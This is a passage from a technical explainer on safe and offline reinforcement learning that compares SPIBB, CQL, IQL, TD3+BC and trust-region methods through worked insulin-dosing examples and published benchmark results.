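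The cancellation shown above is not enough for the proof over a whole episode, because changed doses lead to different states. Laroche and colleagues therefore treat each free choice and the copied choices that follow it as one long step. The clinician made the copied choices with the same probabilities when she produced the data, so the dataset contains samples of how those long steps turn out. This is why the proof assumes that the trusted policy produced the dataset.

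Earlier results needed every state–action pair to be well sampled, which hardly ever happens. Here the clinic chooses m, and the result holds even when some pairs are rarely seen.

The theorem still needs an enormous m, though. Take 25 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.95, δ = 0.05 and returns between 0 and 1. The logarithm is about 25.6. Suppose the trusted policy earns 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6, as in the first experiment below, and the clinic wants a sampling error no larger than that whole gap of 0.2. Solving for m gives

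m = 32 × 25.6 / (0.2² × 0.05²) ≈ 8.2 million visits

for each pair the learner may change. The experiments used thresholds between about 5 and 100. At m = 20, the sampling error in the theorem is about 128, for returns that can't exceed 1.

The required m is large mainly because it grows with the square of 1/(1 − γ), which is 20 here. Removing the term 2^|S| would only reduce m to about 2.7 million. The proof allows for the worst error at every step of a long episode, in any environment. So the theorem explains why copying the trusted policy is sensible, but the evidence that SPIBB is safe at practical thresholds is experimental.

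### What the experiments found

The first experiment used a grid of 25 squares with the goal in the opposite corner from the start. Each move went in the intended direction 75% of the time, sideways 20% and backwards 5%. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 1, discounted more for slower routes. Laroche and colleagues generated a dataset with the trusted policy, trained every method on it, measured the results in the true environment, and repeated this 100,000 times for datasets of 10 to 10,000 episodes. They report the average result and the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), which is the average over the worst 1% of runs. CVaR is the measure that matters for safety, because a clinic has only one dataset, which may be unrepresentative.

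Basic RL beat the trusted policy on average, but some of its runs were catastrophic, even with large datasets. The trusted policy chose some actions so rarely that they appeared only once or twice in thousands of episodes. A method that subtracts a penalty from the reward of rare actions did very well on average when its penalty weight was 0.003. At 0.004 or more, its agent stayed away from the goal, and at 0.002 or less, it behaved like Basic RL. In the worst 1% of runs, SPIBB matched or beat the trusted policy, except that it fell slightly short at low thresholds with only 10 episodes. The capped version did better still, although it has no proof of safety.

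When a random policy produced the data instead, which breaks an assumption of the theorem, both versions still beat the other methods. They weren't completely safe with thresholds of 10 or less and 20 episodes or fewer, and the capped version lost its small advantage.

The second experiment generated a new environment for each run, usually with 50 states and 4 actions, and trusted policies of varying quality. When the trusted policy was barely better than random choice, Basic RL was safer and better on average than SPIBB, which was too cautious on small datasets. When the trusted policy was 90% of the way from random to optimal, only the SPIBB methods were safe in the worst 1% of runs. An experienced clinician is presumably closer to the good policy, and a careless change does the most damage when the trusted policy is already good.

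These are small simulated problems with exact counts, and the experimenters could tune each method's settings using the true environment. A clinic with one set of records would have to choose its threshold without access to the true environment.

### A budget for uncertain changes

With a threshold of 30, an action seen 29 times is untouchable and an action seen 30 times can take all the free probability. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replace this cut-off with a budget. In every state, the new policy must satisfy

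Σ e(s, a) × |π(a | s) − π_b(a | s)| ≤ ε

where the sum runs over the actions and e(s, a) is an error estimate proportional to 1/√N, with N the number of visits. Changing the probability of a rare action uses up the budget quickly, and changing that of a common action uses it slowly.

In the dosing example, if e = 1/√N for simplicity, the errors for small, medium and large doses are about 0.085, 0.141 and 0.316. Shifting probability from small to large doses uses about 0.40 of budget per unit shifted and raises the estimated value by 2.0. Shifting it from small to medium uses 0.23 and raises the value by only 0.5, so shifting to the large dose gains more per unit of budget. A budget of 0.1 allows a shift of 0.25 from small to large, which gives the three doses probabilities of 0.45, 0.25 and 0.30 and an estimated value of about 1.72.

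That is higher than SPIBB's 1.575, but the learner gives the barely tested dose six times as often as the clinician. If the large dose's true value is 0.8, this policy's value is about 1.07, compared with 1.115 for the clinician's rule, so the budget limits the possible loss but doesn't rule it out.

In the random environments, the soft version beat SPIBB on average and in the worst runs. With the strongest trusted policies and fewer than 20 episodes, the soft version became slightly unsafe in the worst 0.1% of runs.

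Nadjahi and colleagues also claimed a proof, but Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022) showed in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* that it is unsound. The proof assumes that the uncertainty at the next step is, on average, less than 1/γ times the uncertainty now. In their counterexample, a single starting state leads at random to n end states. If the data contain 100 visits to the start, spread evenly over four end states, each end state has 25 visits and an error estimate of 1/√25 = 0.2, twice the 0.1 at the start. With γ = 0.95, the assumption allows a factor of only 1.05. In general, the uncertainty grows by a factor of at least √n, so for any γ above about 0.71, two end states are enough to break the assumption. Such violations are not rare, because most actions lead to several possible next states. In the random environments of the original experiments, Scholl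 and colleagues found no case with γ above 0.6 where the assumption held throughout.

Another theorem by Nadjahi and colleagues doesn't use this assumption, but it requires the new policy to look at least as good as the trusted one in every state, judged by the trusted policy's action values. Their algorithms ensure this only if they stop after one round of improvement. The theorem's proof also applies a standard inequality for averages of independent samples to values computed from M̂, which aren't such averages.

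Scholl and colleagues repaired it by adding the missing requirement to the algorithm and estimating the trusted policy's values directly, as the average of the returns that followed each visit. With probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's value is then at most εG_max/(1 − γ) below the trusted policy's in every state, where G_max bounds the size of a return. The proof requires the averaged returns to be independent, which is hard to meet in practice because returns from two visits in the same episode share their later rewards.

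The test of the repaired method used a simulated river with 25 positions, where a boat earns more the closer it stays to a waterfall without going over. The trusted policy earned 29.5, and the best possible policy earns 43.1. The guaranteed minimum can be computed in advance and compared with the actual results. The table gives the average over the worst 1% of 10,000 runs. The version with the sharper inequality accounts for how much the returns vary as well as how many there are.

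| Steps of data | Repaired soft method | Same, with a sharper inequality | Guaranteed minimum for both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 29.7 | 29.7 | 21.5 |
| 100,000 | 30.4 | 30.9 | 21.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 32.1 | 35.4 | 21.5 |

The guarantee held in every run, but a policy with a guaranteed minimum of 21.5 isn't much use when the existing one earns 29.5. The gains are also small for so much data about 25 positions. Scholl and colleagues left the original SPIBB out of this test because a minimum of the same strength needed a threshold of about 1.8 million visits. (With the δ of 0.05 that they state, the formula gives nearly 2.1 million.)

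With the guarantees dropped and every method tuned for performance, a capped version of the soft method was the best of the SPIBB family. Methods that lower the values of uncertain actions did better on average, while methods that restrict the policy did better in the worst 1% of runs, especially with little data.

### When the clinician's rule isn't written down

SPIBB needs the trusted policy's probabilities, but a clinic usually has only records of the doses its clinicians gave. In *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020) estimate the probabilities from those records, as the share of visits to a state in which the clinician chose each action. In the dosing example, 140, 50 and 10 visits out of 200 give estimates of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, which happen to match the true probabilities. With 20 visits, there is a 36% chance that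 the large dose would never appear.

They show that the guarantee then needs an additional error allowance of

(2R_max / (1 − γ)) × √( (3|S||A| + 4 ln(1/δ′)) / 2N )

where R_max is the largest reward, N is the number of episodes and δ′ is a further allowance for bad luck. No choice of threshold can reduce this term. For the 25-state grid with δ′ = 0.05, bringing it down to 0.1 would take about 25 million episodes. It also depends on the number of episodes, however long each one is, because the steps within an episode are related. A thousand meals from one patient say less about the clinician's rule than a thousand meals from a hundred patients.

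In practice the loss was much smaller than this suggests. In random environments, using the estimate was even slightly better on average than using the true probabilities. A harder test used a simulated helicopter with continuous positions and speeds, which no table can list. There the researchers replaced exact counts with *pseudo-counts*, which add up how close the recorded states are to the current one, and used a behavioural clone in place of the trusted policy. They trained on 1,000 datasets of each size and measured how often the result beat the true trusted policy:

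| Method | Reference for uncertain actions | Better than trusted, 3,000 steps of data | Better than trusted, 10,000 steps of data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SPIBB | True policy | 92.8% | 99.2% |
| SPIBB | Neural-network clone | 58.2% | 97.3% |
| Soft version | True policy | 99.0% | 100% |
| Soft version | Neural-network clone | 76.0% | 99.6% |
| Standard deep learner (Double-DQN) | None | 0.1% | 7.6% |

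With 3,000 steps of data, the clone earned 1.47 on average, against 2.27 for the policy it imitated. SPIBB built on the clone earned 2.29, just enough to make up for the clone's errors. Two in five datasets of this size produced a policy no better than the one the clinic would be replacing. A clinic that starts from a clone should first check that the clone performs like the clinician, because SPIBB is safe only relative to the clone.

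### Recommending only a few changes

*Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (Sharma, Benac and colleagues, 2024) lets the learner act only at *decision points*, which are states with at least one action that has enough visits and an estimated value at least as high as the clinician's average in that state. The learner may choose only among those actions. In every other state it outputs DEFER and the clinician decides, so the learner doesn't need to copy the clinician's policy.

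In the dosing example, the clinician's average value is 1.225. The small dose is well sampled, but its value of 1.0 is below that average, and the large dose has too few visits. The method therefore always recommends the medium dose, for an estimated value of 1.5. SPIBB's estimate is slightly higher, at 1.575, because it keeps the occasional large dose. But this method gives the clinic a short list of proposed changes that a clinician can read and reject, which matters more to most hospitals than a small gain in estimated value.

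Decision-point learning also handles cases where a good action leads through many rarely visited states. Suppose one treatment has 200 records and nearly always ends well, but each patient recovers along a different path, so no single later state has many visits. A learner that penalizes every poorly sampled state will reject this treatment. Decision-point learning plans from one decision point to the next and adds up the rewards recorded in between, so it needs many records of the treatment and its outcome but doesn't need any single path to be common.

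Sharma and colleagues report bounds that are tighter than SPIBB's because they depend on the visit threshold and not on the numbers of states and actions. They tested the method on synthetic and real medical datasets. Training doesn't require the clinician's action probabilities, but evaluating the result still requires finding out how the clinician behaves, either by running the system silently alongside them or by estimating its performance from past records. The method also assumes that a clinician is available to take over, so it doesn't suit a device such as an insulin pump that runs overnight without one.

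### Patients who aren't in the records

All of these guarantees concern M\*, so none of them covers a new insulin-sensitive patient when the records include no one like him. Whether SPIBB harms him depends on whether the state includes his sensitivity. Suppose that small, medium and large doses are worth 1.0, −0.5 and −4.0 to him, so the clinician's rule would give him 0.375 on average. If the state doesn't include his sensitivity, the controller uses the same counts for him as for everyone else (140, 50 and 10 visits), and these give no sign of his higher risk. It therefore chooses a medium dose with probability 0.95, which gives him −0.675 on average.

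If the state does include his sensitivity, the controller finds no visits in that state, so it treats every dose as rare and copies the clinician. The clinic would want this, provided that the controller has the clinician's actual rule. Simão and colleagues' estimate of that rule gives every action the same probability in a state that never occurs in the records. The controller would then give him a large dose one time in three, for an average of about −1.17, which is worse than its result when the state omits his sensitivity. Decision-point learning would return DEFER and leave him to a clinician who can examine him.

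## Cautious value estimates with neural networks

SPIBB and its relatives count visits to decide where the learner may change the clinician's policy. Counting fails once states are recorded in detail. Suppose the clinic records glucose to the nearest mg/dL (361 values from 40 to 400), active insulin to the nearest tenth of a unit (101 values up to 10), the carbohydrates in the meal to the nearest gram (151 values up to 150) and the hour of the day. That makes about 132 million states. With 100,000 recorded meals, more than 99.9% of the states have no visits and nearly all the rest have one. At a threshold of 30 visits, every dose counts as rare, so SPIBB copies the clinician everywhere.

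A neural network can instead take the numbers that describe the state and the dose, and output an estimated action value. Similar inputs usually give similar outputs, so data from a meal at 212 mg/dL helps estimate the value of the same dose at 210. But the network also outputs values for doses that nobody gave, and nothing in the output distinguishes them from the other values.

### How overestimates arise and spread

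The standard method, Q-learning, adjusts the network to shrink this error on every recorded step, where s′ is the state that followed:

( r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) )²

The first two terms are the target, which is the reward that followed the dose plus the discounted value of the best dose at the next meal. The network itself estimates this value, and using one estimate to train another is called *bootstrapping*. The dose a comes from the records, but the maximum is taken over every possible next dose a′.

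As with Basic RL in the previous section, choosing the action with the highest estimate tends to select an overestimate. Suppose three doses are each worth 1.0, and each estimate is independently 1 too high or 1 too low with equal probability. The errors average zero, but the highest of the three estimates is 2.0 seven times out of eight, so it averages 1.75.

Bootstrapping then passes the error back to earlier states. Suppose every step has a reward of 1 and γ = 0.9, so the true value is 10. If the network always values some dose that nobody gave at 5% more than the recorded dose, the estimates settle at about 18. At 10% more they settle at 100, and at 12% more they grow without limit, because each round of training multiplies them by 0.9 × 1.12, which is more than 1. *Know Your Boundaries* (Goo and Niekum, 2022) describes this loop as the way offline training diverges.

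An agent that could act in the environment would give the dose, see the poor result and correct its estimate. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the trouble in training comes only from unseen actions, since every state in the formula comes from the data. They cite published scores from D4RL, a standard benchmark for offline learning that uses fixed datasets, including some from simulated robots. The scores are scaled so that a random policy gets about 0 and an expert about 100. On data from an expert hopping robot, soft actor-critic, a method designed for live interaction, scored 0.7, while behavioural cloning scored 109. On data from a random policy for a running robot, soft actor-critic scored 30.5 and cloning 2.1. Expert data cover fewer actions than random data, so a clinic with careful, consistent doctors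 has the harder kind of dataset.

### Conservative Q-Learning

Conservative Q-Learning, or CQL, lowers the values of actions that are missing from the data. Its most common version trains the network to minimise

α × [ ln Σ_a exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, a_data) ] + ½ × (the Q-learning error)²

averaged over the records. The logarithm of the sum is a soft version of the maximum, which is close to the highest value in the state, so minimising it pushes down whichever dose looks best. The next term pushes up the value of the dose in the records. The last term is the ordinary error, which keeps the values of recorded doses close to the recorded results.

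Suppose the clinician gives a small dose 10% of the time, a medium dose 90% of the time and never a large one, and the network values them at 0.5, 1.0 and 4.0. The soft maximum pushes down each dose's value in proportion to exp Q, with shares of 0.03, 0.05 and 0.93. Subtracting the clinician's frequencies leaves a downward push of 0.93α on the large dose and upward pushes of 0.85α on the medium dose and 0.07α on the small one. The recorded results limit how far the values of the small and medium doses can move, but there are no results for the large dose, so its value falls until it no longer affects the soft maximum.

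If a table could hold all the values, the penalty would lower the value of a dose by α(π/π_b − 1), where π and π_b are the probabilities that the new policy and the clinician give that dose. Averaged over the new policy's own doses, this penalty plays the same role as a KL divergence, but it grows much faster as the clinician's probability falls. For the half-and-half policy in the first section and a clinician who gives the large dose 1% of the time, the KL divergence was 1.61 nats and the average penalty is about 24α. If the clinician gives the large dose 0.01% of the time, they are 3.91 nats and about 2,500α.

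Kumar, Zhou and colleagues prove that, for a large enough α, the estimated value of the policy is no higher than its true value. This holds only on average over the policy's doses, so CQL may still overestimate doses that the clinician often gives. They also prove a safe improvement result like SPIBB's, but its error term shrinks only with the number of visits to each state, so the guarantee is weak when most states were visited only once. Both results apply only to the environment that produced the data. If a new patient is twice as sensitive to insulin, the medium dose is just as common in the records, so CQL doesn't lower its estimated value.

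In the experiments, CQL did about as well as or slightly better than earlier methods on data from a single policy, and much better on mixtures of data from different policies. For a walking robot with a mixture of random and expert data, CQL scored 91.1 and the best other method scored 2.7.

### Implicit Q-Learning

Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, avoid the problem by never asking the network about an unseen action during training. Implicit Q-Learning, or IQL, has three parts:

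- State value V: minimise |τ − 1(Q(s, a) < V(s))| × (Q(s, a) − V(s))²
- Action value Q: minimise (r + γV(s′) − Q(s, a))²
- Policy π: maximise exp(β(Q(s, a) − V(s))) × ln π(a | s)

Every a in these formulas is a recorded action. In the formula for V, 1(…) is 1 when the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise, so errors where the recorded dose is worth more than V get a weight of τ, and the others get 1 − τ. At τ = 0.5, V is the average value of the clinician's doses. As τ approaches 1, V approaches the value of the best dose in the records.

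In the state from the previous section, the records contain small, medium and large doses in shares of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, with estimated values of 1.0, 1.5 and 3.0. V is then about 1.23 at τ = 0.5, 1.38 at 0.7, 1.73 at 0.9 and 2.70 at 0.99.

The formula for Q replaces the maximum over next doses with V(s′). Applying the same lopsided average to the whole target would make an ordinary dose look excellent if a patient happened to do well on it. Fitting Q separately averages out that luck.

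The policy step is weighted behavioural cloning, which gives more weight to records with better-than-expected doses. At β = 0 it is plain cloning. In the example, a policy that fits the weighted records exactly gives the large dose 25% of the time at β = 1 and 92% at β = 3.

This is a problem if the large dose looks good only because its ten recorded patients were lucky. If its true value is 0.8, as in the previous section, the policy with β = 3 is worth about 0.84, compared with 1.115 for the clinician's rule. IQL protects against doses that nobody gave, but it lacks SPIBB's protection against doses that did well by chance in a few patients.

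Kostrikov and colleagues compared the methods on nine locomotion datasets and six mazes that a four-legged robot has to cross. The larger mazes have few or no complete good routes in the data, so a method has to join parts of different attempts. Each total is a sum of the normalised scores:

| Method | Locomotion, total of 9 | Mazes, total of 6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Behavioural cloning | 466.7 | 100.2 |
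| TD3+BC | 677.4 | 163.8 |
| CQL | 698.5 | 303.6 |
| IQL | 692.4 | 378.0 |

### TD3+BC

Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, asked how little they would have to change to make an ordinary method work offline. They started from TD3, which trains one network for values and another for the policy, and added a single cloning term. The policy network is trained to maximise

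λ × Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²

where π(s) is the dose it recommends and a is the recorded dose. The Q term rewards doses that the value network rates highly, and the squared difference holds the policy near the clinician. The factor λ is a setting α divided by the average size of Q, so that measuring rewards in different units doesn't change the balance.

Suppose the clinician gave 4 units, and the value network's estimate rises by 0.5 for each extra unit. The best compromise is then λ/4 units above the clinician's dose, so the policy recommends 4.5 units with λ = 2 and 9 units with λ = 20. The value network's target also uses the policy's next dose, so the cloning term keeps bootstrapping near the data too.

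When clinicians disagree, the squared difference in the cloning term can pull the policy towards a dose that none of them gave. If half give 4 units and half give 8 in the same state, it pulls the policy towards 6.

Fujimoto and Gu report that this one change matched the best existing methods on the benchmark and more than halved the computation. The table above supports this for locomotion, but TD3+BC scored almost nothing on the largest mazes. *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Tarasov, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) added several recent design choices to TD3+BC and reported state-of-the-art results when training continued with live interaction.

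### Setting the caution without a simulator

Every method has a setting that controls how far the policy may move from the data. Increasing α makes CQL more cautious and TD3+BC less cautious. Lowering τ and β makes IQL more cautious.

In the insulin example, each reading earns a reward between −5 and +1, so with γ = 0.9 every true value lies between −50 and 10. The clinic can calculate this range in advance, so it knows that an average prediction of 30 is wrong, whatever the patients are like.

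| Method | Signs of too little caution | Signs of too much caution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CQL | Predicted values climb past the highest possible return | Predicted values sink far below the clinician's actual returns, and the policy only copies the records |
| IQL | A few records carry nearly all the weight in the policy step, and the policy's loss rises on held-out patients while it falls on the training patients | All the weights are close to 1, and the doses match a clone's |
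| TD3+BC | Recommended doses move far from the recorded ones while predicted values keep climbing | Recommended doses are as close to the recorded ones as a clone's |

Very negative values in CQL may mean that α is too high, but Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning over Behavioral Cloning?*, treat them as a sign that the value network has overfitted. They address this with dropout, which randomly switches off units of the network during training, here with a probability of 0.4. When the values stay fairly stable, they use a different regulariser that lets the network fit more detail. They choose among policies using only the training data, and say that this procedure doesn't settle every tuning question.

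A sensible routine for the clinic is to train several versions, the first close to cloning and each later one less constrained, and discard any whose value estimates are impossible or still growing. The remaining versions can then take the held-out test from the previous section, which needs the clinician's dose probabilities. If ten versions each have a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one does can be as high as about 40%, so the clinic should test each at the 0.5% level.

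A clinic without a simulator should expect lower scores than the published ones. For IQL, Kostrikov and colleagues used τ = 0.9 and β = 10 for the mazes but τ = 0.7 and β = 0.5 for tasks with human demonstrations. In *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Kang, Ma and colleagues (2023) found that setting τ too high cut IQL's total score by 16.2%, and that omitting reward rescaling cut it by 17.2%. They could measure these losses because they could run each policy.

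### When offline reinforcement learning beats cloning

All this tuning is worthwhile only if the result is better than a clone. Kumar, Hong and colleagues compare the two using a number C\*, the largest ratio between how often the best possible policy would reach a state and action and how often they appear in the data. If the data come from the best policy, C\* is 1. For tasks where the total return can't exceed 1, such as those that end in success or failure, the shortfalls from the best policy are at most about

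cloning: (C\* − 1)H/2 + |S|H/N

cautious offline learning: √(C\*|S|H/N) + C\*|S|H/N

where N is the number of recorded steps, H is 1/(1 − γ), and the formulas leave out constants and logarithms. The cautious learner here subtracts a penalty from the reward of rarely seen actions, as a stand-in for methods such as CQL.

With 25 states, H = 20 and 100,000 steps, the limits at C\* = 1 are 0.005 for cloning and 0.076 for offline learning. At C\* = 1.01, cloning's limit rises to 0.105 and offline learning's stays at 0.076. Increasing the data to ten million steps then lowers offline learning's limit to 0.007, but cloning's only to 0.100, because more data can't fix the demonstrator's mistakes.

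With perfect demonstrations, Kumar, Hong and colleagues prove that no offline method can do better than cloning in the worst case, logarithms aside. The advantage moves to offline learning under these conditions:

- The demonstrations are slightly imperfect, or episodes start from different states than they did in the data.
- Only a few states are critical, meaning that most actions there are costly mistakes. Elsewhere, rewards can show that several actions are good enough, while a clone spends its data on copying the exact choice.
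- The data are noisy but include the states that the best policy would visit. The shortfall then grows with the square root of H and not with H itself.

If every state is critical, as on a path along a cliff edge, the second condition fails.

Their experiments compared cloning with CQL on the same expert data. The clone had an advantage, since they reported its best result at any point in training. The figures are average success rates over three runs:

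| Task, expert data | Cloning | CQL, untuned | CQL, tuned offline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medium maze | 53.2% | 20.8% | 55.9% |
| Medium maze, varied starts | 55.2% | 19.0% | 67.0% |
| Large maze | 4.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Robot arm: close, open, grasp | 17.4% | 20.0% | 49.7% |
| Robot hand: open a door, human data | 86.3% | 70.3% | 79.1% |

Untuned CQL was usually no better than cloning. After tuning, it was clearly better with the robot arm but still worse on the door. With data from a noisy expert, including failed attempts, CQL reached 85.7% to 92.4% on three robot-arm tasks, compared with 14.5% to 33.2% for cloning the same amount of expert data.

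That is the strongest result in favour of offline learning, but a clinic can't use it directly, because nobody should make dosing errors to add variety to a dataset, as one can by having a robot drop blocks. The clinic has to rely on variation that already exists, such as differences between doctors. If the doctors all follow the same protocol closely, a clone may do just as well and is much simpler to check.

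### The value network may not be the limit

Most of this work assumes that poor value estimates hold offline learning back. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* by separately varying the amount of data used to train the value networks and the amount used to train policies from them. The stage where extra data improves performance most is the bottleneck. They covered three ways of learning values and three ways of turning values into a policy, in eight environments and 15,488 runs.

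The three ways of getting a policy were IQL's weighted cloning, a policy loss like TD3+BC's, and taking the highest-valued of several actions sampled from a clone. The choice often mattered more than the way of learning values. The loss like TD3+BC's did as well as weighted cloning or better in 15 of 16 settings. These scores all use IQL's value networks:

| Task | Weighted cloning | Loss like TD3+BC's | Best of sampled actions |
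| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walking robot, exploratory data | 99 | 191 | 140 |
| Running robot, exploratory data | 71 | 101 | 77 |
| Kitchen tasks | 80 | 86 | 75 |
| Large maze | 12 | 17 | 24 |
| Robot arm from images | 23 | 20 | 14 |

The large maze is an exception. Value networks that learned only the value of the data-collecting policy scored 0 there with every method of extracting a policy, so the value estimates limited performance.

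Park and colleagues give two reasons why weighted cloning is weak. A high β gives a few records nearly all the weight, so the policy overfits. Weighted cloning also can't go beyond the recorded actions. If the records at some glucose level contain doses of 4 and 6 units, its average dose stays between them, while a loss like TD3+BC's can reach 7 if the value network's estimate rises in that direction. A wrong 7 only lowers the score in a benchmark, but with insulin it is the kind of untested dose that the clinic wanted to avoid. Park and colleagues' advice to always prefer a loss like TD3+BC's therefore doesn't apply to insulin without a strong cloning term. Their tests also covered only continuous actions, not a choice among three doses.

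They then asked whether policies fail in familiar states or in new ones. They kept training IQL agents with live interaction on six tasks and measured how far each policy's actions were from those of a strong expert in three sets of states: the training data, held-out data, and the states the policy itself visited. In many of the tasks, only the error in the policy's own states fell, and that error also predicted performance best. This is policy-induced shift again, so a policy can have a low error on held-out patients and still choose poorly in the states it reaches, just as a clone can.

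Data that covered more states generally helped, even when they came from an expert with random noise added to its actions. Park and colleagues also improved many results by adjusting each action, when the policy was used, in the direction that raised the value network's estimate. This is risky for a dosing controller because it relies most on the value network in the states with the least data.

Later work qualifies the finding but does not overturn it. *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025) presents both policy losses as options for IQL, while the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes IQL with weighted cloning. The clearest evidence that better value estimates still help comes from *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026). Its method trains the value network on several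 consecutive recorded rewards before using an estimate. With γ = 0.9, an overestimate of 3 adds 2.7 to the target after one step but only about 1.8 after five. Because the recorded rewards come from the clinician's own later doses, they also pull the estimates towards the values of her policy, so the method needs less pessimism. Kim and Oh report that it consistently beat single-step methods on the standard benchmark, and they prove that the resulting policy does at least as well as the one that generated the data.

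## Updating the policy when the dynamics may change

SPIBB, CQL and similar methods learn from records of another policy's decisions. Once the clinic deploys a new policy, it collects records of that policy's doses and can update the policy again, as often as it likes. For each update, it has to choose how much to change the policy and assume that patients will respond next month as they did last month. In the simplest case, patients' responses don't change, and only the size of the update matters.

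### Mixing a little of a new policy into the old one

A policy that always takes the action with the highest estimated value can do much worse than the policy it replaces. *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) scales values so that a policy earning the maximum reward at every step is worth 1. If the value estimates are off by as much as e in some state, the new policy can be worse than the old one by 2γe/(1 − γ), which is 0.9 when γ = 0.9 and e = 0.05.

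Their alternative, *conservative policy iteration*, mixes a fraction α of the candidate policy π′ into the current policy π:

π_new(a | s) = (1 − α) π(a | s) + α π′(a | s)

With α = 0.01, the clinic follows the candidate policy at an average of one meal in a hundred and the current policy at the rest.

Whether this helps depends on the candidate's *advantage*. The advantage of a dose is its action value minus the current policy's average value in that state, so it is positive when the dose is better than what the clinic usually does. Let Ā be the candidate's average advantage over the states the current policy visits, and let ε be the largest absolute value of its advantage in any state. The candidate may be worse than the current policy in some states, as long as Ā is positive.

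The guarantee follows in four steps:

1. The mixed policy's gain is 1/(1 − γ) times α times the candidate's average advantage over the states that the *mixed* policy visits.
2. The clinic can measure only Ā, the average over the states that the *current* policy visits.
3. Until the candidate chooses a dose for the first time, the two policies visit the same states. The chance that it has already chosen one, weighted by the discount, is αγ/(1 − γ(1 − α)).
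4. In the states that follow, the candidate's advantage could be −ε where the clinic expected +ε, so the average is wrong by at most 2ε times that chance.

Putting these together,

gain ≥ (α/(1 − γ)) × ( Ā − 2αγε/(1 − γ(1 − α)) )

Suppose γ = 0.9, Ā = 0.1 and ε = 1. Replacing 1 − γ(1 − α) with the slightly smaller 1 − γ weakens the bound a little and makes it easy to solve:

gain ≥ 10α × (0.1 − 18α) = α − 180α²

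The best choice is α = 1/360, so the clinic should let the candidate choose about one dose in 360. This guarantees a gain of 1/720, or about 0.0014 on a scale from 0 to 1. At α = 1/180, the guaranteed gain is zero. At α = 1, a complete switch to the candidate, the formula allows a loss of 17, although the largest possible loss is 1. Because no policy can be worth more than 1, the clinic can make at most 720 such updates before it runs out of candidates with an average advantage of 0.1.

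Kakade and Langford report that a two-state example attains their bound for every α, so nobody can improve it without assuming more about the environment, even though these steps seem unreasonably small. They also assume that the learner can start episodes from states it chooses, which lets it test the candidate in situations that the current policy rarely reaches. This is possible in a simulator, but a clinic can't return a patient to 210 mg/dL to try again.

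### Trust regions

Mixing policies is awkward when they are neural networks, because the clinic would have to keep every old network to run the mixture. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) extends the bound to any new policy that assigns probabilities to actions. It replaces α with the *total variation distance* between the old and new policies, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in their action probabilities. If the clinician gives the large dose 1% of the time and a new policy gives it 50% of the time, the distance is 0.49.

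The squared total variation distance is never larger than the KL divergence, so limiting the KL divergence also limits the distance. TRPO therefore searches the set of policies whose KL divergence from the current policy is at most δ, called the *trust region*, for the one with the highest estimated advantage.

The theory requires a limit on the divergence in the worst state, which *Mirror Learning* (2022) describes as intractable to compute in large problems, so TRPO limits the average divergence over visited states instead. TRPO also takes much larger steps than the theory recommends. With δ = 0.01 nats, the average total variation distance can be as high as 0.07, about 25 times the 1/360 above. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) reports that trust-region steps usually improve the policy anyway. Both that paper and *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) derive a limit, which depends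 on δ, on how much a single step can worsen the policy.

A limit on the average KL divergence between the old and new policies still allows large changes in rare states. Suppose that a glucose level of 210 before a meal accounts for 1% of a clinic's visits, and the current policy gives a large dose there 1% of the time. If the average limit is 0.01 nats and the update changes nothing else, the divergence in that state can reach 1 nat, enough to raise the probability of a large dose from 1% to about 36% in a single step.

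Many small updates can also add up to a large change. If the current policy gives the large dose 1% of the time in some state, and each update may move the policy by 0.01 nats in that state, the first update can raise the large dose to 2.7%, the second to 5.3%, and the tenth to about 50%. The ten steps total 0.1 nats, but the final policy is about 1.6 nats from the starting one. Each trust region is centred on the latest policy rather than the clinician's, so it does not keep the policy close to the clinician's over many updates.

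Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, is a simpler successor that removes the incentive to change any action's probability by more than a set ratio. *Mirror Learning* notes that PPO trains well on a wide range of tasks but fails to limit the size of its updates, whether measured by KL divergence or probability ratios. Research on training language models still starts from the same bound, which *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) restates. According to *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025), conservative policy iteration still has no version for approximate value functions that keeps its guarantee at every step.

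### Improving a policy inside a learned model

A clinic would rather test new doses on a *world model*, a simulator learned from its own data, than on patients. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) describes two ways this can go wrong, both of which get worse with large policy updates.

The model may be wrong about states and actions that are rare under the current policy. If the clinic hardly ever gives large doses, the model's errors about them barely affect its training loss. The model can then wrongly predict a high reward for large doses, and a policy that plans with it can give those doses to real patients.

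The model may also merge states that look alike under the current policy. Suppose a network represents ordinary and insulin-sensitive patients in the same way because they do equally well under small doses. One patient in ten is sensitive. A large dose gains 2 points for an ordinary patient and loses 20 for a sensitive one, so giving it to everybody loses 0.2 points on average. The clinic needs to separate the two groups before giving large doses, but its current data doesn't train the network to distinguish them.

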